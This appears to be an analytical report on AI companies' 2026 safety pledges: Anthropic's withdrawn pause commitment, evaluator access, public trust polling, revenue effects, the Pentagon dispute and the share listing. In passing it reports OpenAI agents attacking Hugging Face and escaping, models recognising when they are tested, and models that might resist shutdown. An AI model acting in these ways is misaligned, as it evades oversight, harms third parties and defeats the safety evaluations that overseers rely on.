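Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. That day Amodei promised that it would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. This sounds much like the pause commitment Anthropic had withdrawn in February, and in some ways stronger, because he mentioned no exception for careless rivals. But the two promises work differently:

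| | Former pause commitment | Listing-day promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's capabilities get ahead of the safeguards required in the policy | Anthropic lacks confidence that its systems are safe and under human control |
| Who decides | Anthropic, against published thresholds | Amodei didn't specify |
| If rivals continue | It still applied, with an exception that grew broader | He gave no exception, but the prospectus rules out pacing alone |
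| How Anthropic can change it | A published revision approved by the board | No stated procedure |

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that passes most of its tests, and a rival is a month from releasing something better. The old commitment let outsiders ask whether the model had crossed a published threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place. Under the new promise, they can only ask whether Anthropic is confident, and the company can always say yes. Anthropic also told investors that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. This makes its confidence harder to justify and harder for outsiders to check.

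The share prospectus is much less bold than Amodei's promise. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will let evaluators in even if other companies don't, but will pace the frontier only if the whole industry does. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called frequent, overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" in the prospectus. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers probably weighed those words more carefully than the ones Amodei posted on X. Anthropic had already argued in June that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

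Even so, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The delay would last until January, or longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its security and alignment work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to his plan, lists several other steps from the essay. Anthropic was holding back new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had also imposed a 14-day ban on using any new model that advances the frontier to help build its successors, except in safety work.

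One commentator quoted there accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling the delay "heroic moral restraint". The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and said the reason was to protect its model weights from theft. Amodei is therefore less likely to have invented the safety explanation for his essay, though a company can have several reasons for the same delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up almost half its lead.

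Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait is less impressive, because Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The difference fits his view that a company can slow down only so much on its own.

Freedom Bunker also reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast in November as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's remaining promises of delay apply to "highly capable" models, and one sign of such a model is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The finding suggests that Anthropic may have to apply those promises soon, but it doesn't prove that the company has crossed the threshold, because METR's baseline may not match the policy's. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

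### Whether people believed the new pledges

Some critics judged the pledges by the companies' record. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called Amodei's November essay "very good" but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He meant its lobbying, especially the draft federal bill it had shared in October, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, but said he would start viewing it as "basically a good actor again" if it proved him wrong.

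Nathan Calvin's October criticism of Anthropic is the clearest case of someone citing the withdrawn pause commitment. Mowshowitz records that it was only one of Calvin's nine complaints, along with Anthropic's computing deals, its use of AI to speed up its own research, and a letter to Congress that played down its models' hacking. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled three of the nine better, but the pause commitment wasn't one of the three.

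Mowshowitz has doubts about the risk assessments that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic already keeps one framework for legal compliance and another for its real decisions, so he thinks it might do the same with the assessments.

Many of the other objections would apply even to a company with a perfect record. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought the proposed waiting periods were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that anyone can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, and feared that companies would continue "with a stamp of approval". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the plan would protect large developers from competition. The article also questioned METR's independence, because Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who is married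 to the company's president, co-founded one of METR's funders.

Many people welcomed the pledges without mentioning the old ones. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security company, called METR's access to Anthropic "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped it would become standard. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security said that evaluators who can see how a company reached its answers are more likely to find what it overlooked. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also thought having the evaluators was better than not having them, but warned that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

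Mark Zuckerberg called the White House accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Altman and Zuckerberg had an interest in praising their own companies' promises. The security specialists had less reason to flatter Anthropic, though their firms may benefit if outside testing becomes common.

These reactions suggest that the companies' earlier conduct had lost them some trust among people who follow AI policy closely. The pause commitment was a small part of that loss, and critics discussed Anthropic's lobbying and OpenAI's treatment of its two-month-old pledge at greater length. People may also have welcomed METR's access because of past disappointments, since evaluators inside a company can check some things that outsiders previously had to take on trust.

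### What the companies had done by December

| Pledge | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic admits evaluators with employee-like access | Largely kept, with one organisation |
| OpenAI does the same | Partly kept, through narrower pilots |
| Accord signatories work with an outside evaluator | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI, unconfirmed at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, holds back releases and makes new models wait 14 days | Under way, by Amodei's account |
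| Developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI | No such agreement |
| Governments coordinate globally | Steps towards a US–China hotline for incidents, without limits on pace |
| Anthropic takes as long as safety requires | Too vague and too recent to test |

No company had fully delivered the access it promised in September, though Anthropic came close. In December Mowshowitz judged that the evaluator commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality", largely because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. That helps explain the shortfall, but it is a weak excuse because companies knew they had trade secrets when they made the promise.

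Anthropic also kept releasing models while it called for a slower pace. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more powerful models on 9 November. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing." Amodei had likewise written in the September essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

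### Incidents and criticism as causes

The incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than criticism of broken promises does. The August pauses came within weeks of the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the September pause came within days of another escape. Amodei said he wrote his first essay because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. By contrast, criticism after Anthropic's February rewrite led to no known pause in the five months before the incidents.

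In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incidents and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Altman had made his pledge two months earlier, so the suit can't have prompted it.

There were other pressures. Coxon resigned days before Amodei published his September essay. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which led some readers to dismiss the essay as marketing. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay in pretraining.

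Past promises probably influenced what the companies offered. Amodei responded to the incidents by proposing evaluators who would check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments, rather than another set of thresholds. By November he was writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

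## Public opinion, customers and investors up to November 2026

Most American voters already agreed with Amodei that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Only 15% of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in November and December 2025 trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, according to Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*. Trust this low can't fall much further, so polls of the whole public may barely change even if a weakened commitment disappoints everyone who notices it.

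### Trust in OpenAI and Anthropic by name

The polling company Morning Consult asks Americans every day how much they trust particular brands to do the right thing. Respondents can answer "a lot", "some", "not much", "not at all" or that they have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. Net trust is the share who trust a company minus the share who don't.

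| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it a lot or some | 32% | 17% |
| Trust it not much or not at all | 23% | 9% |
| Don't know or have no opinion | 44% | 73% |
| Net trust | +9 points | +8 points |
| Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 | −2.2 points | +1.4 points |

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment between those two Aprils, and OpenAI loosened its framework at the start of the period. The figures therefore span both changes, but the effect of either can't be separated from that of other events that year. Large technology companies attributed layoffs to AI, and chatbots were at the centre of several mental-health and privacy scandals. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favourable towards AI in general, after two years in which their views had improved.

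The changes are also small enough to be due to chance. Morning Consult collects between 700 and 5,000 answers a month for each brand. Even with 5,000 answers each April, sampling error could produce an apparent change of about 2 points for Anthropic or 3 for OpenAI. If a tenth of the people who trusted Anthropic had stopped having an opinion of it, its net trust would have fallen by 1.7 points, too little to distinguish from sampling error.

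The gains and losses also do not match the companies' records on safety reports. Google's Gemini gained 6 points, the most of any leading AI brand, although Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card. xAI, which took even longer to publish its first model card, lost the most, 5.5 points, but its chatbot had also posted antisemitic remarks.

Anthropic did much better in a ranking of the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America, coming 15th to OpenAI's 68th, as Axios (2026) reported in May. The result probably differs from Morning Consult's because the Harris Poll (2026), which compiled the ranking, lets people rate only companies they are at least somewhat familiar with. Among the minority who had an opinion of Anthropic in Morning Consult's poll, about 65% trusted it, against 58% for OpenAI.

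Harris interviewed people from 13 February to 3 March 2026, so some rated Anthropic before it withdrew the pause commitment on 24 February and others afterwards. But only about 325 people rated each company, too few to compare those two groups usefully. Anthropic also has no earlier score for comparison, because Harris first included it in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Other pollsters conducted interviews that month. The interviews for YouGov (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) ended shortly before the rewrite. Those for ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), Demand Progress (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) took place shortly after it.

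| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 13–16 February | US adults | Use of AI and trust in it |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Chatbots, smart devices and AI's effects |
| ITIF | 25 February | 1,976 adults | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
| Demand Progress | 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Whether government may compel AI companies to give it access |
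| Change Research | 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Military use of AI and the same dispute |

Pew finished polling the day before the rewrite and ITIF polled the day after it, but they asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't show how opinion changed. Even if the questions had been identical, it would have been hard to attribute a change to the rewrite, because the Pentagon dispute reached its deadline three days later. Anyone who changed their mind about Anthropic that week was much more likely to have heard about the dispute than about the rewrite.

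A survey question in June was more closely related to safety frameworks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 30% of adults trusted the US government more than Anthropic to determine whether a model is safe, while 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. That is a poor result for Anthropic, but nobody had asked the same question before February, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. Only 51% of the 1,690 people in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) recognised the name of Anthropic's Claude, against 90% for ChatGPT.

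### How people judge a broken promise

An experiment could answer the question that these polls can't, and political scientists already have a suitable design. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested whether the public punishes a president for inconsistency itself. They asked people about a president who threatens to use force and then backs down, and about one who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. People who value consistency should object to both, whether or not they favor using force.

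A researcher could adapt this for an AI developer by randomly assigning people to four groups and giving each group a different short story. In two of the stories, the company has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind, and in the other two it has promised nothing. In each pair, one company pauses and the other releases its model. Suppose 40% of people disapprove of the company that releases after promising nothing, and 55% disapprove of the one that releases after promising to pause. The 15-point difference would be the audience cost in Fearon's strict sense, because both companies release their models and only the promise differs. Comparing the two companies that pause would show whether people give credit for keeping a promise.

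No one is known to have run such an experiment on an AI company that drops a safety promise. Even a clear result would show only what people think after someone tells them about the promise, and most of the public hasn't heard of these policies.

Research on other industries is mixed on how consumers respond when companies behave badly or take a public stand. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where Their Mouths Are* (2023) describes a study that used a database of negative incidents at more than 200,000 companies and found a weak consumer response. It explains that consumers depend on the media to hear of incidents, that changing what they buy may require a sacrifice, and that they cannot keep track of thousands of incidents a year. Research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago found that companies' positions on social issues did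 have financial effects, which faded but were still detectable a year later. Whether a company gained or lost depended on its existing customers.

The findings are compatible if people respond mainly to what they hear about. A revised safety framework is like the thousands of incidents that most shoppers miss, while a public fight with the government is more like a stand on a social issue. Neither study is about AI, though, and cancelling a chatbot subscription is easier than changing banks or moving a factory's orders.

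Americans have also been using AI more while trusting it less. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% of adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in leading AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and had fallen to 8.5 by April 2026. A forecast of cancellations based on the trust figures would have been wrong about the direction.

### How fast growth hides lost customers

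Anthropic put its revenue run rate at $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and at more than $30 billion on 6 April. Those dates are 53 days apart, and the pause commitment ended between them. If growth was steady, the time that revenue took to double was:

53 days × ln 2 ÷ ln(30 ÷ 14) ≈ 48 days

A company growing at that speed makes up a sudden 5% loss in about three and a half days (48 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.95)). If Anthropic's run rate had reached $16.6 billion on 24 February and customers worth 5% of it had left at once, it would have fallen to $15.8 billion and returned to $16.6 billion by the end of that week. Outsiders who saw only the figures for February and April would have seen revenue double.

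But even after regaining its old level, the company would have been 5% lower on 6 April than without the loss, at $30 billion a year instead of $31.6 billion. An announcement of "more than $30 billion" is consistent with either figure.

Later in the year growth was slower. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter was $4.8 billion, according to figures for investors that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats from the Wall Street Journal. Revenue for the whole first half was $16.3 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. The third brought $16.8 billion, an increase of about 45%. At that slower pace a loss stays visible for longer:

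| Revenue lost at once | Time to regain it at the February–April pace | Time to regain it at 45% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Less than a day | 2 to 3 days |
| 5% | About 4 days | About 13 days |
| 20% | About 16 days | About 55 days |

Since companies publish revenue quarterly at best, even a 20% loss could come and go between two reports.

The slowdown is unlikely to be a delayed response to the rewrite, because revenue more than doubled in the quarter right after it. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker third quarter mainly to products. He says that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and that another Anthropic model, Fable, had problems with data retention. He also mentions claims that customers buy less in that season. Business customers can evidently move their spending within a few months when a rival's model is better, so switching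 costs don't fully explain why nobody seems to have moved over a safety policy.

OpenAI's figures are less helpful. The company reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and a later report on the chatbot market in The American Bazaar (2026) gave no newer weekly count. Estimates of OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026 range from about $50 billion to nearly $70 billion, which is too wide a range to detect a loss of a few per cent.

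ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to figures from the analytics company Apptopia in Fortune (2026). In 2025, OpenAI also loosened its framework and released GPT-4.1 without a system card. But Google's Gemini gained 10.5 points and xAI's Grok gained 13.6, which together account for all of ChatGPT's 23.8-point loss. People leaving because OpenAI had broken safety promises would probably not have chosen Google or xAI, whose own safety reports were late that year.

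Business customers have different worries. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that 53% of 820 corporate decision-makers surveyed in early 2026 named privacy and security among the main barriers to adopting AI. A bank worried about its customers' records has much more reason to ask how long Anthropic stores data than whether it would stop training a future model.

No customer is known to have cited a weakened safety framework as the reason for leaving a developer. A few customers probably left for this reason without saying so, since companies seldom explain publicly why they change suppliers and individuals have no reason to announce why they cancel a subscription. By contrast, many people said in February 2026 that they were leaving ChatGPT because of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

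### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions, but Anthropic insisted on prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, and officials threatened to cancel the company's contract and name it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also risked losing the trust of researchers who had joined the company for its promises of responsible development if he gave way.

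Amodei refused, and Anthropic lost the $200 million contract on Friday 27 February, three days after it withdrew the pause commitment. The Pentagon formally named it a supply-chain risk in early March. The contract was a small loss because Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to replace it in about a day, even if all $200 million had been due within a year. The supply-chain label was more dangerous because it threatened Anthropic's partnerships with other businesses. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's ban, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026).

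Hours after Anthropic lost the contract, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the department had accepted red lines in that agreement too, but some people on social media called for users to abandon ChatGPT.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app as on the day before. Over the next few days, uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about a quarter on each of those days, so some of the new users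 were paying.

The effect on ChatGPT as a whole was much smaller than the uninstall figure suggests. Lee doesn't say how many people removed the app, and its daily users worldwide rose by 3% on the Monday. Visits to its US website were 17% lower on Sunday than on the previous Monday, but people may use it less at weekends. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

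Whether Claude's gain lasted depends on the measure. ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store War* (2026). The share of chatbot referrals to other websites that came from Claude more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April, as TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026) reported. Daily use of the app held up for much longer. Apptopia's monthly briefs, beginning with its March edition, Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), give the following shares of daily US users of the main chatbot apps:

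| Month | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | About 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |
| May | About 17% | Not given |
| July | 16.6% | Not given |
| August | 14.4% | Not given |

Claude's daily users peaked in June and had fallen by 12.4% by August, according to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Claude's share was still many times what it had been at the start of the year. Apptopia changed the list of apps it compared during the year, so small differences between months mean little.

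The dispute explains only part of this growth. Claude had been climbing since late January, and Anthropic had run a Super Bowl advertisement. Apptopia's March brief gave most of the credit to better products and advertising campaigns, but Apptopia wrote it before it had figures for March, when daily users almost tripled. In the April brief, its researcher Tom Grant described that jump as "a step function, not a trend line". Card payments fit the earlier explanation better. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) reported that new paid subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, so much of that rise came before the contract ended.

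In March Indagari, which tracks card spending by about 28 million US consumers, said that Claude's paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. By June it put the growth in paying consumers since January at only about 75%, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Some people may have subscribed in the excitement and cancelled later, or Indagari may have counted subscriptions differently the second time.

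A lasting loss for ChatGPT is even harder to find. Its share fell by 3.3 points in March, after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but it had fallen by about as much in February, when the agreement existed for only the last day or two. In April it fell by less than a point. Most of Claude's new users apparently kept using ChatGPT. According to Apptopia's June brief, 65.8% of people who used Claude's app in May also used ChatGPT's, up from 58.3% in January.

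Anthropic kept one commitment and withdrew another in the same week, and consumers visibly responded only to the one it kept. The dispute over that commitment was easy to follow. A cabinet member had set a deadline, the company had refused, and anyone who wanted to take its side could download an app. The commitment it withdrew, to pause, concerned only future models. Users also reacted against OpenAI, although it hadn't broken any safety promise, because they disliked its new customer or the way it had stepped in after Anthropic lost the contract.

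Party loyalty mattered at least as much as concern about safeguards. Change Research found that 47% of voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats favored Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans favored Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Donald Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so downloading Claude was also a way to oppose him. Some critics doubted that Anthropic had sacrificed anything. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argued that mass surveillance was already illegal, so the company already had the protection it claimed to be fighting for.

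One episode isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A company that held to a safety limit without a famous opponent might gain no customers. Anthropic might have lost some users over its rewrite if reporters and customers had had no other news about the company to discuss that week. A better comparison would be a developer that weakened a simple, well-known promise while its products, prices and relations with the government stayed the same, but that hasn't happened yet.

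### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, nearly nine months after the rewrite. Investors paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had aimed for, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company sold 956 million shares and its founders sold another 23 million, for a total of about $81.3 billion. Private placements were to add $26 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, although Amodei had promised that morning to take as long as safety required.

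The sale valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion at its last private funding round. As with OpenAI's funding round in 2024, such an increase rules out a collapse of confidence but not a smaller loss. The closing price on the first day implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, which is less than bettors had expected. In early September, they gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would end the day worth at least $2 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). But the Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11% since early October, which is enough to explain the difference.

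Investors had little reason to miss the pause commitment. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. A firm promise to stop would have been a serious risk to that plan. The rewrite may therefore have made the shares easier to sell, though no one has measured this.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also concedes that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The pause commitment was designed for this situation, which the company now describes to investors as a risk they must accept. Such warnings protect a company from later lawsuits, and Jay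 Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, told CBS that long lists of them are common. They are therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks each danger is.

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. Its response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, during preparations for the sale, fits that view. Anthropic pointed to its safety tests and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The newspaper said the policy "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards", which described the version Anthropic had abandoned in February much better than the one in force. The policy still reassured people after its central promise had gone, which suggests that the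 rewrite had done little to reduce the policy's publicity value.

Anthropic told investors that it might face political backlash and closer scrutiny, as it had in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Apptopia, CNBC had reported that the prospectus would list public hostility to AI and its data centres as a risk. WGCU reported that technology shares fell after the November midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down. These risks affect the whole industry, so they could hurt a company even if it had kept its promises.

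Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, probably to 2027, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The delay was costly, and investors may have wanted evidence that OpenAI could control its models. However, the delay followed an accident rather than a change to the company's safety policy.

Shareholders who dislike a future change to Anthropic's safety policy will have little say in it. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the bodies meant to check changes to the policy. Ordinary shareholders can still sell, and the share price gives outsiders a daily measure of investors' reactions that they didn't have in February.

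If Anthropic weakens another commitment, an analyst can compare the change in its share price that day with the rest of the market. If its shares fell by 3% while those of similar companies fell by 1%, the 2-point difference would be worth about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, far more than any fine under California's law. The analyst would still have to rule out other news and ordinary volatility. Anthropic's shares fell by 13% from open to close on their first day of trading.
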